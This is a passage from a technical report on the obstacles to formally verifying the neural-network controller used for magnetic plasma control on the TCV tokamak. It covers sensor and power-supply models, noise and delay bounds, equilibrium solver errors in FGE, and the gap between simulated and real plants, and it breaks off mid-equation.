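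The critic's score also mixes safety with performance. Without a termination penalty, a plasma that tracks perfectly but is lost after 6.9 milliseconds has a Q-value of about 0.5, and so does one that survives indefinitely while earning half the reward. A penalty lowers the first plasma's score, but discounting shrinks the penalty the later the loss occurs, so a plasma that is lost late enough can still score as high as the safe one. A threshold on Q therefore can't reliably separate safe plasmas from unsafe ones, and a barrier function would need training on safety alone.

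Finally, the team fitted the critic to sampled trajectories, while a certificate has to satisfy its inequalities everywhere in the region. When Li, Zhong and colleagues left out counterexample training on the cart-pole, all the controllers passed the test on sampled trajectories, but none of the certificates passed formal verification. The simulator should make it easy to generate training data for a TCV certificate. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, show how to learn Lyapunov functions from data from other versions of a controller, which would allow the reuse of stored training runs. They showed improved performance only in simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor, so a certificate learned this way would still need formal verification.

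That check would need a V or h defined on the plant's state and the references, with a threshold (ρ for V, zero for h) that includes every allowed handover plasma and excludes every unsafe state. A tool would then have to verify the one-step inequality for the actor and plasma model together, under all allowed disturbances. The largest system with a full proof in these studies has eight dimensions, while TCV's plant has about 100. Retraining the actor together with its certificate might make verification easier. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes using the verifier's bounds as a training objective, which made a planar quadrotor model five times faster to verify than counterexample training did. But the proof would apply to the new actor, not the one that controlled TCV in 2022.

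## Ninety-two measurements in and nineteen voltages out

The actor receives 92 sensor readings and returns 19 voltage requests, which the power supplies do not reproduce exactly. Certificates and reachable sets concern the plant's state, which the actor never receives. A closed-loop proof therefore needs models of both the sensors and the power supplies.

### What the sensors measure

Tracey and colleagues give the breakdown of the 92 readings:

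| Signal | Number | What each one measures |
|---|---|---|
| Flux loops | 34 | Magnetic flux through a loop of wire |
| Field probes | 38 | Magnetic field at one point |
| Coil currents | 19 | Current in one coil circuit |
| Ohmic current difference | 1 | Difference between the currents in the two ohmic circuits |

The last reading, the difference between the two ohmic currents, is redundant because the actor already has both. It is still useful to know because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the stray field of TCV's two ohmic circuits is smallest when their currents are equal.

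Every loop and probe responds to the coils, the vessel and the plasma at once, so the actor can detect a displacement only by combining many readings. No single reading gives the plasma's height, outline or total current. TCV's cameras show the plasma, but their images aren't available in real time.

The plasma's vertical velocity is even harder to infer, and Cruz and colleagues note that the feedback loop has to stabilise it as well as the position. The actor has no memory, so it can't work out velocity by comparing successive readings the way a PID controller does. A moving plasma induces currents in the vessel that affect the loops and probes, so a single set of readings contains some information about velocity. It is unknown how much of that information the actor uses.

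### The sensor map inside the loop

In the standard benchmarks the controller reads the state, so u = π(x). On TCV the loop is

u = π(h(x), r),

where h is the *sensor map*, which gives the 92 readings for a state x, and r stands for the references, which a tool knows in advance. The plasma's pressure and current profile also affect the readings, so x has to include β_p and q_A here.

A tool could avoid modelling h by bounding each reading separately and passing the resulting box to the actor. This is sound, but it discards the relations between readings, which the actor needs to locate the plasma. Suppose a probe above the plasma reads b + z and one below it reads b − z, where b is a background field from the coils and z is the plasma's displacement. Subtracting the readings gives 2z. If b lies between −1 and 1 and z between −0.1 and 0.1, the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A tool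 that treats the readings as unrelated bounds each between −1.1 and 1.1, and so bounds their difference between −2.2 and 2.2, a range eleven times too wide.

Splitting the input ranges is a poor remedy. Halving both ranges gives four boxes, and the box with a high first reading and a low second reading still allows a difference of 2.2. The tool can't discard that box, because some real states produce readings inside it. Halving all 92 input ranges once gives 2⁹² ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ boxes, and a tool that checked a billion of them per second would take more than 150 billion years.

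The 92 readings are not independent, because they are all functions of one state. The number of dimensions they have depends on whether the vessel currents are counted. With those currents, the plant's state has about 100 dimensions, so the readings could vary in every direction except the redundant one. The vessel currents make up 80 of those dimensions, and Wang and colleagues note that designers often neglect them while the plasma's shape is steady. Without them, FGE's equilibrium depends on 22 numbers: 19 coil currents, the plasma current, β_p and q_A. Halving the range of each gives about 4 million pieces.

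Cruz and colleagues provide some evidence that even fewer directions matter for vertical motion. They reduced a high-order model of TCV's plasma response, validated the smaller model and derived their controller from it. A proof could also use a reduced model, but it would need a guaranteed bound on the effect of what the reduction left out.

To keep the relations between readings, a tool has to propagate the state through h. It could enclose the readings between linear functions of the state,

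Hx + h₀ − e ≤ h(x) ≤ Hx + h₀ + e,

and substitute these into its linear bounds on the actor. In the two-probe example, b then cancels and the tool gets the exact answer. Splitting also becomes more effective, because one cut in the plasma's height narrows every reading that depends on height.

A guaranteed e is hard to find. The coils and vessel contribute to each reading in proportion to their currents, so that part of h is exactly linear. The plasma's contribution comes from the equilibrium solver, which computes one state at a time. Wang and colleagues point out that the same currents and plasma parameters can in general have more than one equilibrium, although in practice engineers assume only one. If there were two, h would have two values, and a sound tool would have to include both.

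### Proofs that go through a sensor

Researchers who verify camera-based controllers face a similar problem with many more inputs. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied controllers that receive a 96 × 96 pixel image. No formula gives the image for a state, so they trained a small network to generate it from two state variables and replaced the camera with this network. The verification tool could then propagate boxes of states through the generated image, the controller and the plant for 20 steps, splitting only the state and not the 9,216 pixels.

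Earlier work had used image generators that also take random inputs, and a verification tool has to allow for every value of those inputs. Geng and colleagues compared generators with and without random inputs on the same starting boxes, and found that just two random inputs made the safety margins 1.9 to 69 times less precise. Noise on the TCV sensors would enter a proof in the same way, adding 92 unknowns at every step, though each might have a much smaller effect than an input that can alter a whole image.

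They also compared ways of splitting the starting set. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, halving every range at once made 16 pieces per split and left 22% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds. Halving one variable's range at a time reduced this to 8%. To choose the variable, the method simulated both halves and picked the cut that most changed the controller's actions over the whole run. A rule based only on the present action never cut the cart's velocity, since a single image doesn't show it, and left 86% undecided. The plasma resistance R_p is similarly hidden, because it changes the readings only later, through its effect on the plasma current.

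On average, the image generator and controller together caused 67% to 78% of the over-approximation, and the plant's equations caused the rest. The proofs apply only to the loop with the artificial camera, and Geng and colleagues tested the camera's accuracy but did not bound its error. TCV has an advantage because its sensor map comes from known physics, so engineers can analyse the map for error.

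A second approach treats all sensing errors as one bounded disturbance. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the controller receives x + e, the true state plus an error within known limits. For each state on a grid, the method computes the smallest safety margin that any allowed sequence of errors could produce. A state is safe if its margin is positive.

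Lin and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that steers by camera along a runway and to a rover that avoids obstacles in the dark. The rover's controller was a neural network, so they first used α,β-CROWN to bound its output at every grid point, which took about 30 minutes. In a simplified rover problem, the unsafe region computed with NNV, an established set-based tool, was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs. They also tested a conventional rover controller by simulating 10,000 random error sequences from each grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found.

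| System | What the controller receives | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill (Geng and colleagues) | 9,216 pixels | 2 | 99% of starting set decided |
| Pendulum (Geng and colleagues) | 9,216 pixels | 2 | 96% decided |
| Cart and pole (Geng and colleagues) | 9,216 pixels | 4 | 92% decided |
| Braking car (Geng and colleagues) | 9,216 pixels | 4, two of them constant | 44% decided |
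| Taxiing aircraft (Lin and colleagues) | Estimated position and heading | 3 | Proof for errors up to a limit |
| Rover (Lin and colleagues) | Estimated position and heading | 3 | Safe region computed |
| TCV | 92 readings | About 100 | No published proof |

These results suggest that many inputs are manageable if few state variables lie behind them. TCV has far fewer inputs than a camera but far more state variables than any of these systems. A grid with 100 points in each of 100 dimensions would have 10²⁰⁰ points, so the method of Lin and colleagues could apply only to a drastically reduced model. The method is also designed for a controller that works from an estimate of the state, and the actor never explicitly computes one. Lin and colleagues leave more general sensor maps to future work.

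### Magnetic control as a partially observed problem

Wang and colleagues write the TCV control problem in a form that separates the sensors from the rest. The task is to choose a controller π that minimises the total shape error Σ d(sₜ, sₜ*), where sₜ* is the target shape and

- sₜ = S(F(Iₜ, θₜ)) is the actual shape,
- oₜ = O(Iₜ, θₜ) is the set of sensor readings,
- Vₜ = π(oₜ) is the set of coil voltages.

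Here I stands for the currents in the coils and vessel, and θ for the plasma's internal parameters. F solves for the magnetic flux, S extracts the shape from it, O is the sensor map h, and circuit equations give the currents at the next step. A verification tool would have to bound each of these functions too. The control problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*. If the controller received the shape, currents and parameters directly, O would be unnecessary and the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process.

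The best controller for a partially observed problem generally uses the whole history of readings, but the actor uses only the latest set. A proof would have to show that the same voltage command is acceptable for every plasma that could have produced those readings.

Wang and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as one approximate solution to this problem and propose another. Their system reconstructs the plasma from the readings. A neural network then takes the target shape and the estimated plasma parameters and returns coil currents. Lower-level classical controllers produce those currents and stabilise the plasma. To justify this design, they assume that the coil currents follow their targets perfectly and that the vessel currents can be ignored. The network has to learn only static equilibria, so training took about 6 hours on one GPU. Its median error was about 18 amperes per coil.

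In tests on TCV, the system's outline error for a plasma with one X-point was about 7 millimetres once the plasma was diverted, despite a pressure disturbance from beam heating. In a symmetric plasma with two X-points, the system balanced the X-points better on average than a fast linear controller had in a similar discharge. In an asymmetric one, it did worse than an existing controller with explicit shape feedback.

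One discharge ended in a disruption that a proof covering only the controller and plasma could not have ruled out. The system began an early shutdown as planned, but the rapid change in plasma current triggered TCV's disruption detector. The protection system then disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption.

The team designed a correction for the field produced by the hidden vessel currents. It worked in simulation, but they left it out of the experiments because noise and artefacts can affect real-time estimates of these currents. They also found that a fast estimate of the plasma's radial position could differ from the full reconstruction by several centimetres, which is more than the 2-centimetre tolerance on shape.

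This design would make some open-loop proofs easier. For instance, a tool could check that the network never requests a coil current above its limit. But a closed-loop proof would have to include the reconstruction software, which fits an equilibrium to the readings, so the main difficulty would shift from verifying the controller to verifying that software. The formulation also leaves out sensor noise and delays, which the 2022 team included in training.

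### How much noise to allow

TCV's raw signals pass through filters and conditioning electronics before they reach the controller. Degrave and colleagues modelled this stage as a fixed delay plus Gaussian noise, which they fitted to data from a steady phase of operation. The simulator added new noise at every step.

Worst-case tools need a noise limit that holds for the whole discharge. The controller receives 92 × 10,000 = 920,000 readings in one second. If their errors are independent, about 2,500 of them will exceed three standard deviations, and the chance that at least one will exceed five is 40%. At six standard deviations, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

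A tool that limits the error in each reading to six standard deviations must allow for all 92 errors reaching that limit together, each in the most harmful direction. If every reading affects a voltage equally, the voltage can then shift by 6 × √92 ≈ 58 times the typical effect of the noise. A much tighter option is to limit the combined error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, each measured in standard deviations. The combined error is usually near 9.6, and the chance that it exceeds about 13 at least once during the discharge is also about 0.2%. With a limit of 13, the largest voltage shift is only 13 times the typical one. Even so, the tool must allow for noise that pushes the plasma the same way at every step, whereas random noise mostly averages out.

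Whether a specification holds can depend on the exact error limits. Lin and colleagues set the limits for their taxiing aircraft from a test set of images. They proved the aircraft safe for limits that covered 99.68% of the observed errors, but at 99.7% the aircraft could leave the runway under the same controller. In a one-second TCV discharge, 0.3% of the control steps is 30 steps.

The noise model is based on steady operation, but a specification for a full discharge also covers ramps and shape changes. The model also omits calibration errors, which stay the same from step to step and so don't average out. Including them would add 92 unknown constants to the specification, one for each sensor.

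### What delays add to the state

During training, the actor's input at each step was the previous step's observation, and the sensors and power supplies added delays of their own. If the delays total d control steps, the voltage at the coils at step k is, apart from noise and offsets,

Vₖ = π(h(xₖ₋d), r).

The next state now depends on xₖ₋d as well as on xₖ, so a tool has to carry the past values as extra state variables.

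To model delay, a tool can calculate each command as soon as the readings exist and store the 19 voltages until they take effect, instead of storing 92 old sensor readings per step of delay. This works because the actor has no memory and its references follow a fixed schedule, but it requires all the sensors to have the same delay. If the total delay isn't a whole number of control steps, the voltages change partway through a step, and the tool has to divide the step at that moment.

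Delay also changes what a stability proof must show. In the simplified model of vertical motion, feedback with a delay τ gives

ż(t) = γz(t) − kz(t − τ).

Any k above γ stabilises the plasma if there is no delay, but with a delay of τ, a stabilising k exists only if γτ is below 1. The TCV plasma's growth rate of 1.4 kHz would therefore require a total delay of less than 0.71 milliseconds. At a delay of 0.2 milliseconds, k would have to lie between 1,400 and about 7,000 per second. Above that range, the controller overcorrects and the oscillations grow. A proof would therefore need both a lower and an upper limit on the actor's response. These figures apply only to feedback on position, since a controller that also used velocity could tolerate more delay.

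### Nineteen commands and their power supplies

The 19 outputs go to two ohmic circuits, 16 poloidal field coils (eight on the inner side of the vessel and eight on the outer side) and one circuit inside the vessel for vertical control. This last circuit has an upper and a lower winding, which carry current in opposite directions, and a fast switching power supply. The team left it disconnected in the droplet experiment because they considered its fast fields unnecessary, so the actor in that experiment could influence the plasma through only 18 circuits.

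The TCV controller has 19 outputs, while no ARCH-COMP controller has more than 6. The extra outputs add little computation, since a tool needs 38 linear bounds per step instead of 12. The greater risk is that the tool stores the commands as a box, with a separate range for each voltage, which allows all 19 voltages to err at once in whichever directions move the plasma furthest.

The coils don't receive exactly the voltages that the actor requests. In the training model of Degrave and colleagues, circuit i receives

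Vᵢ(t) = uᵢ(t − τ) + bᵢ + δᵢ,

where τ is a fixed delay, bᵢ is a fixed bias and δᵢ is a random offset that stays constant throughout a simulated run. A tool could let δᵢ change at every step, which would be sound but would include voltage patterns that the model never produces. The tighter option is to treat the offsets as unknown constants. With one offset per circuit, the tool would then have to handle the following quantities:

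| Quantity | Numbers | How they change |
|---|---|---|
| Currents in the coils, vessel and plasma | About 100 | According to FGE |
| Plasma parameters (R_p, β_p, q_A) | 3 | Constant during each training run |
| Power-supply offsets | 19 | Constant during each training run |
| Commands that have not yet taken effect | 19 per step of delay | Move forward one place at every step |
| Sensor noise | 92 | New values at every step |

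Degrave and colleagues call their model a conservative approximation of the real power supplies, which use electronic switches called thyristors. That standard is reasonable for training, but a proof has the stricter requirement that the model allow every voltage the real supplies could produce.

### Coils that stick at zero

The training model fails that standard when a coil's current reverses, because a real supply can then stick at zero if the requested voltage is too low. The model can't reproduce this with any choice of delay, bias and small offset, because its coils always respond to the voltage.

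A sound model would need two modes for each circuit, each with its own equations. In a simple version, the current responds to the voltage as usual in the normal mode. The circuit enters the stuck mode if its current reaches zero while the requested voltage is below a threshold V_min. The current then stays at zero until the requested voltage exceeds V_min. Models that combine continuous motion with sudden switches are called *hybrid systems*. Tools such as CORA can analyse them, but handling the switches takes a lot of computation.

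The analysis takes so much computation because different states in a set reach the switch at different steps. Suppose a coil's current is uncertain by 20 amperes either way and falls by 2 amperes per control step. Part of the set then crosses zero at each of 20 consecutive steps. If the coil could stick at any of them, the tool has to track 21 cases, including the one in which it never sticks. Three such coils give 21³ = 9,261 combinations. The tool can merge cases to reduce this number, but each merger enlarges the over-approximation.

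Degrave and colleagues found the sticking hard to model, so they relied on a reward for avoiding currents near zero. They showed that this worked on TCV.

That result is good evidence about the recorded crossings, but it doesn't prove that the actor always avoids sticking. The reward penalized slow crossings but didn't forbid them. The simulated power supplies never stuck, so training never included recovery from a stuck coil.

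A proof of avoidance would let the tool use the ordinary power-supply model without a stuck mode, provided that engineers had measured V_min reliably. The tool would have to show that in every reachable state where a coil's current is close to zero, the actor requests at least V_min in the direction that carries the current through zero.

An open-loop check of the actor can't establish this for a coil whose current has to cross zero in both directions. The actor must request +V_min for some input and −V_min for another, both with the coil's current near zero. Because its output varies continuously with its inputs, it must request zero voltage for some input between those two. Only a closed-loop analysis could show that the plasma never produces those readings.

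## The plasma simulator as the model to be verified against

A closed-loop proof needs a model of the plasma and the metal around it, as well as the sensors and power supplies. FGE is the obvious choice because the actor was trained in it. FGE began in Francesco Carpanese's doctoral thesis at EPFL, *Development of free-boundary equilibrium and transport solvers* (2021), and Heiß and colleagues set out its current equations in December 2025. A verification tool would have to bound the solutions of these equations for a whole set of plasmas at once.

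### One time step of FGE

The coils and the vessel obey a circuit equation:

V = M_ee·İ_e + M_ey·İ_y + R_e·I_e.

I_e lists the currents in the coils and vessel, and a dot means a rate of change. V lists the applied voltages, which are zero for the vessel, and R_e contains the resistances. I_y lists the plasma current at each point of a grid over the vessel's cross-section. The matrices M_ee and M_ey contain inductances, which determine how much voltage a changing current in one place induces in another. The M_ey term describes how a moving plasma drives currents in the wall.

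The plasma reacts to unbalanced forces far faster than these currents change, so FGE assumes that the forces balance at every time step. For a plasma that is the same all the way round the ring, this gives the Grad–Shafranov equation:

Δ*ψ = −4π²[μ₀R²p′(ψ) + T(ψ)T′(ψ)].

The unknown ψ is the magnetic flux at each point of the cross-section. R is the distance from the machine's central axis, μ₀ is the magnetic constant, p is the pressure, T is R times the toroidal field, and a prime means a derivative with respect to ψ. The operator on the left is Δ*ψ = R·∂/∂R(R⁻¹·∂ψ/∂R) + ∂²ψ/∂Z², where Z is the height. The right-hand side is proportional to R times the plasma's current density and is zero outside the plasma. At the edge of the grid, ψ must equal the flux that the plasma, coils and vessel produce together.

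FGE writes p′ and TT′ as sums of fixed functions with adjustable coefficients. In the 2022 version, the total plasma current I_p, the normalised pressure β_p and the central safety factor q_A determined these coefficients. The user supplies β_p and q_A, but I_p needs its own equation. Degrave and colleagues used a lumped equation with a plasma resistance R_p and a self-inductance L_p. The FGE model with these two parameters treats the plasma as one rigid ring of conductor:

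L_p·İ_p + M_pe·İ_e + R_p(I_p − I_ni) = 0.

M_pe is the inductance between the plasma and the other conductors, and I_ni is the part of the current that external systems such as particle beams drive directly.

None of these equations can be solved alone. The plasma's current distribution depends on ψ, which depends on that distribution and on the currents in the metal, which depend in turn on how fast the distribution changes. FGE therefore solves for everything together. It replaces each rate of change with the difference from the previous time step, divided by the length of the step, and collects the mismatches in all the equations into a list F(x), the *residual*. Newton's method then improves a guess x by solving

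J·δx = −F(x)

for the correction δx, where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of F's derivatives. Each time FGE evaluates F, it searches the flux map for X-points and points of contact with the wall and locates the boundary again. It stops when the residual is smaller than a set tolerance. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, a simulated TCV discharge needed an average of 2.1 iterations per time step.

| Unknown | Number for TCV | What determines it |
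|---|---|---|
| Flux ψ at the grid points | 28 × 65 = 1,820 | Force balance |
| Coil currents | 19 | Circuit equation |
| Vessel currents, as modes | 80 | Circuit equation with no applied voltage |
| Profile coefficients | 3 | I_p, β_p and q_A |
| Plasma current | 1 | Plasma-current equation |

Of these roughly 1,900 unknowns, only the last one and the 99 conductor currents have their own dynamics. These 100 values determine the flux and the profile coefficients, provided the equilibrium is unique.

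### No formula for the next state

Unlike the competition plants of Sasaki and colleagues, which have the explicit form ẋ = f(x, u), FGE defines the next state xₖ₊₁ as a solution of

F(xₖ₊₁, xₖ, Vₖ, p) = 0,

where Vₖ is the set of coil voltages and p the set of plasma parameters.

A tool could try to follow the solver, since each Newton iteration is an explicit calculation, but the bounds would be poor. For example, Newton's method solves y² = 1 by replacing a guess y with y − (y² − 1)/(2y), which moves every guess between 0.9 and 1.1 to within 0.006 of the solution. Interval arithmetic treats the three appearances of y as unrelated and returns the range from 0.78 to 1.21, which is wider than the range of initial guesses.

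Another option is to treat FGE as a *differential-algebraic system*, in which some unknowns have rates of change and others only have to satisfy an equation at each moment:

ẋ = f(x, y, u) and 0 = g(x, y, u).

Althoff and Krogh, in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Differential-Algebraic Systems*, compute reachable sets for such systems when ∂g/∂y is invertible. They replace f and g with linear functions plus sets that contain every possible linearization error. They can then solve the linear version of g for y and substitute the result into the linear version of f. This leaves a linear differential equation with an uncertain input, which zonotope methods handle well.

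Their example was a power grid with 14 differential and 28 algebraic variables. The work grows with the third to fifth power of the number of variables, depending on how nonlinear the system is. Without splitting, going from 42 variables to 1,900 would multiply the work by about 100,000 to 200 million.

FGE doesn't quite have this form, because its circuit equation contains İ_y, the rate of change of an algebraic unknown. A change of variables would fix this for the coils and vessel. If the state is the flux through each conductor, λ = M_ee·I_e + M_ey·I_y, the circuit equation becomes λ̇ = V − R_e·I_e. The plasma-current equation would need separate treatment, because M_pe changes with the plasma's shape.

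The plasma boundary causes more trouble. According to CORA's *Reachability Analysis for Continuous Systems*, the tool accepts differential-algebraic systems if f and g are sufficiently smooth. In the Grad–Shafranov problem the region that the plasma occupies is itself an unknown, as *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods for the Grad-Shafranov free boundary problem* (2023) notes, and the rule that fixes its edge has a kink. If ψ is highest at the plasma's axis, the boundary value is, in simplified form,

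ψ_b = max(ψ_wall, ψ_X),

where ψ_wall is the highest flux on the wall and ψ_X is the flux at the X-point. When the X-point takes over from the wall, ψ_b stays continuous but its derivatives jump. Verification tools can bound a maximum, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), but here the maximum is inside an equation that still has to be solved.

A real discharge can pass very close to this kink. Heiß and colleagues chose TCV discharge 61400 as a test partly because its active X-point formed right beside the wall. Even a narrow set of states around that moment would contain both limited and diverted plasmas.

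The X-point's location can also be very sensitive to the flux ψ. A small change δψ moves the X-point by about −H⁻¹∇(δψ), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of ψ at that point. In a perfect snowflake, two X-points merge and H becomes zero. Any bound on the X-point's position therefore becomes useless as the plasma approaches the shape the snowflake controllers were trained to produce.

### Proving that an equilibrium exists

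Rigorous methods for equations that only a computer can solve are based on interval arithmetic with outward rounding, so every calculated range contains the exact value. For ordinary differential equations, validated solvers prove that a solution exists and compute bounds on it for a whole set of starting points, as in *A counterexample to the pointwise validity of an asymptotic mean value property* (2026).

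The *interval Newton method* does the same for implicit equations. *Oscillatory motion to collision and infinity* (2026) uses it in a proof about orbits in the Earth–Moon system. The user picks a box Y that should contain the solution and a point m inside it, then calculates

N = m − [J(Y)]⁻¹·F(m),

where [J(Y)]⁻¹ is a set that contains the inverse of every Jacobian possible in the box. If N lies inside Y, there is exactly one solution in Y for every allowed parameter value, and it lies in N.

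For the equation y² = s, with s between 0.9 and 1.1, we can take Y = [0.9, 1.1] and m = 1. The residual at m lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the derivative 2y lies between 1.8 and 2.2, so N is about [0.944, 1.056]. This is inside Y, so the test succeeds for all values of s at once. The other solution, −√s, lies outside the box and doesn't affect the test. But as s approaches zero, the two solutions merge, the range of the derivative includes zero, and the test fails.

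Tokamak equilibrium problems can also have more than one solution. Pentland, Amorisco and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple solutions to the static forward free-boundary Grad-Shafranov problem on MAST-U*, studied one moment of a discharge in a British tokamak. They used FreeGSNKE, a solver based on Carpanese's work on FGE. After finding one equilibrium, they multiplied the residual by a factor that becomes infinite at that solution, which kept the solver from returning to it. The solver then found a second equilibrium for the same coil currents, plasma current and profile coefficients. The first was a diverted plasma deep inside the vessel, and the second was a limited plasma touching the outer wall.

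The measured plasma current was about 756 kA. When Pentland and colleagues raised it in the calculation, the two solutions merged near 806 kA, and the remaining one disappeared beyond about 814 kA because the wall could no longer contain the plasma. So within 8% of a real operating point, the equilibrium can be non-unique or fail to exist. The team never found a third equilibrium, but their search method can miss solutions.

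Nobody appears to have made the same search on TCV. A proof about TCV could still hold if a second equilibrium existed, as long as the two stayed well apart. At each time step, the tool would show that exactly one solution lies near the previous state and follow that solution. The proof would have to exclude states where solutions merge, because J has no inverse there and the differential-algebraic method fails too.

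An interval Newton test works only if J varies little across the set, and a set wide enough to cover the possible handover plasmas may be far too wide for that. Splitting the set brings back the problem of 100 dimensions. The number of unknowns is a smaller obstacle, because inverting a matrix with 1,900 rows takes several billion operations, which a modern computer can do quickly.

### From the grid to the exact equation

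An interval Newton proof would cover FGE's equations on its grid. The physical equation governs the flux at every point of the cross-section, so a proof about that equation must also bound the discretization error.

*Existence of analytic non-convex V-states* (2024) surveys the methods for such proofs. The usual approach is to compute an approximate solution and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. In outline, let Y₀ bound the correction that one Newton-like step would make to the approximation, and let Z bound how far apart that step can leave two nearby guesses, as a fraction of their original distance. If

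Y₀ + Z·r ≤ r, with Z below 1,

then there is exactly one true solution within a distance r. With Y₀ = 0.001 and Z = 0.5, for example, the exact solution is at most 0.002 away. Researchers have used versions of this argument for periodic solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and for many elliptic equations, the class to which Grad–Shafranov belongs.

Computer-assisted proofs can handle an unknown boundary, as they have for V-states, which are rotating patches of swirling fluid whose outline is part of the solution. But a proof that a particular patch exists covers only one solution. A tokamak proof would have to enclose the equilibria for every combination of about 100 currents and the plasma parameters, and repeat this at every time step.

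According to Pentland and colleagues, mathematicians proved in the 1970s that solutions exist, and in some cases are unique, for simplified versions of the plasma equilibrium problem. *Generic properties of free boundary problems in plasma physics* (2021) continues this work. The simplified versions typically assume that the flux has the same value everywhere on the edge of the domain. In a real tokamak, the flux varies along the edge and depends on all the currents inside, so the theorems don't transfer directly to FGE. No published method appears to enclose free-boundary tokamak equilibria over a set of states.

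### Errors from the solver, the grid and the time step

FGE's tolerance limits the residual F(x), but the error in the state is about J⁻¹F(x), which can be much larger than the residual where J is nearly singular.

In 2023, Tracey and colleagues loosened the simulator's tolerance from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which made training two to three times faster. They saw no significant effect on how well the actor controlled the simulated plasma. The change was sensible for training, but a proof must account for the worst way the errors could add up.

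FGE scales its variables to a size of about one. A one-second run has 50,000 time steps, five for each control step. Suppose each time step adds an error in the state as large as the tolerance. If these errors never shrank, the total could reach 5 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which is larger than the variables themselves, but only 0.0005 at 10⁻⁸. If feedback in the closed loop shrinks old errors by 2% per time step, the total can't exceed 50 times a single error, or 0.005 at the looser tolerance. But a verification tool can use this smaller bound only after it has proved that the loop shrinks errors.

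A theorem could instead cover every state whose residual is below the tolerance. It would then hold for any solver that meets the tolerance. This would include the solver the Swiss Data Science Center's *FastPlasmaSim* project has since added, which is more than twice as fast as FGE's original method.

TCV's grid points are about 2 centimetres apart, which is also the specification's tolerance on the plasma's outline. FGE interpolates between grid points and can locate the boundary much more precisely, but a theorem about the physical equation would need a proved bound on the interpolation error. That bound would take up part of the 2-centimetre tolerance.

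The time step adds an error that could hide an instability. FGE evaluates the equations at the end of each step, a scheme known as implicit Euler, which artificially damps oscillations. (The explicit Euler method used to convert the ARCH-COMP benchmarks to discrete time amplifies them.) Treat the closed loop as a simple oscillator with angular frequency ω and growth rate a. With a time step δ, the simulated oscillation grows at a rate of only about

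a − ω²δ/2.

At 200 oscillations per second and FGE's training step of 20 microseconds, the second term is about 16 per second. An oscillation that really grows by a factor of e every 0.1 seconds has a = 10, so it would die away in the simulation. A proof that oscillations stay small in FGE could therefore hold for the program but not for the equations it approximates. This matters in practice because the snowflake plasma that disrupted in 2023 was lost to growing vertical oscillations, although there is no evidence that the time step caused them.

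### The linearised model

FGE can also produce a much simpler model, which is valid near one equilibrium. It starts by dividing the unknowns into static ones x_S, such as the flux, and dynamic ones x_D, mainly the currents in the coils and vessel. Near the equilibrium, force balance gives the static changes in terms of the dynamic ones:

δx_S = −(∂F_S/∂x_S)⁻¹·(∂F_S/∂x_D)·δx_D + (a term for the inputs),

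where F_S is the part of the residual that contains no rates of change. Substituting this into the remaining equations gives

δẋ_D = A·δx_D + B·δû and m = C·δx_D + m₀.

A, B and C are fixed matrices, m is the list of sensor readings, and m₀ contains the readings at the equilibrium. The input δû contains the changes in coil voltage and plasma parameters, along with their rates of change.

This model has the explicit form that verification tools are designed for, with a linear sensor map. Its size depends on the number of conductor currents, not the grid, so for TCV it would have about 100 state variables instead of 1,900 unknowns. It keeps the vertical instability, the currents induced in the vessel, and the plasma's change of shape as it moves. A tool could propagate zonotopes through it with little error, so most of the difficulty would come from the actor.

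Heiß and colleagues tested the linear model's accuracy using Anamak, a fictitious tokamak they use for benchmarks. They simulated a diverted plasma for 100 milliseconds under feedback control and disturbed it with brief high voltages on one coil. For small displacements, the linear model matched the full simulation almost exactly. A significant mismatch appeared only when a disturbance pushed the plasma into the wall, changing it from diverted to limited. The mismatch shrank again when the controller brought the plasma back.

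One linear model therefore can't cover the main TCV experiment of 2022, which went from a limited plasma to a diverted one and back. A proof would need a series of models, each valid in its own region, and would have to show that the plasma passes from one region to the next. The derivation also assumes an unchanging equilibrium, which is only approximately true during a ramp.

Even inside one region, the match on Anamak is a test result and not a bound. A sound version would replace the first equation with

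δẋ_D ∈ A·δx_D + B·δû ⊕ L,

where L is a set that contains everything the linear model leaves out. Where the equations are smooth, L shrinks by a factor of about four when the region's width halves. Finding L requires bounds on how the equilibrium's response varies across the region, which again means enclosing solutions of the Grad–Shafranov equation. This may be a more realistic target than enclosing the full simulator, because the region can be small and can stay away from the switch between limited and diverted plasmas.

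### Safe in FGE and safe on TCV

Suppose that a tool overcame all these obstacles and proved that the actor meets its specification in FGE. To make the same claim about TCV, we would have to write the real plant as

ẋ = f_FGE(x, u, p) + w(t),

where f_FGE is the rate of change that FGE's equations imply and w is the model error, the difference between FGE and the machine. The first theorem assumes that w is zero. A theorem about TCV would need a set W that certainly contains the real w, and a proof that the actor copes with every w in W.

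Some of what w contains is known. The 2022 version of FGE did not model the transport of heat and current, so it described the plasma's profiles with three numbers. A real plasma can have profiles that no choice of those numbers reproduces. FGE can now calculate how the current profile spreads, but its user still has to supply the pressure and conductivity. FGE also assumes that the plasma is identical all the way round the ring, so it can't produce any instability that varies around it, including some that cause disruptions.

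FGE's accuracy also varies across the state space. Before a proof could exclude the regions that Degrave and colleagues call "poorly represented", someone would have to define each one by inequalities in the state. The verification tool would then have to show that no trajectory enters them. It could use FGE for this only if FGE is accurate up to the edge of each region.

The best evidence that w is small is the controllers' zero-shot transfer to TCV. If FGE had badly miscalculated the forces on the plasma, the discharges with unstable plasmas would probably have ended within milliseconds. The experiments support Degrave and colleagues' conclusion that a model of this kind is accurate enough to develop controllers that transfer to hardware.

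They do not provide a bound on w, partly because feedback hides model error. In the simplified model of vertical motion, an error w in the plasma's velocity gives

ż = (γ − k)z + w,

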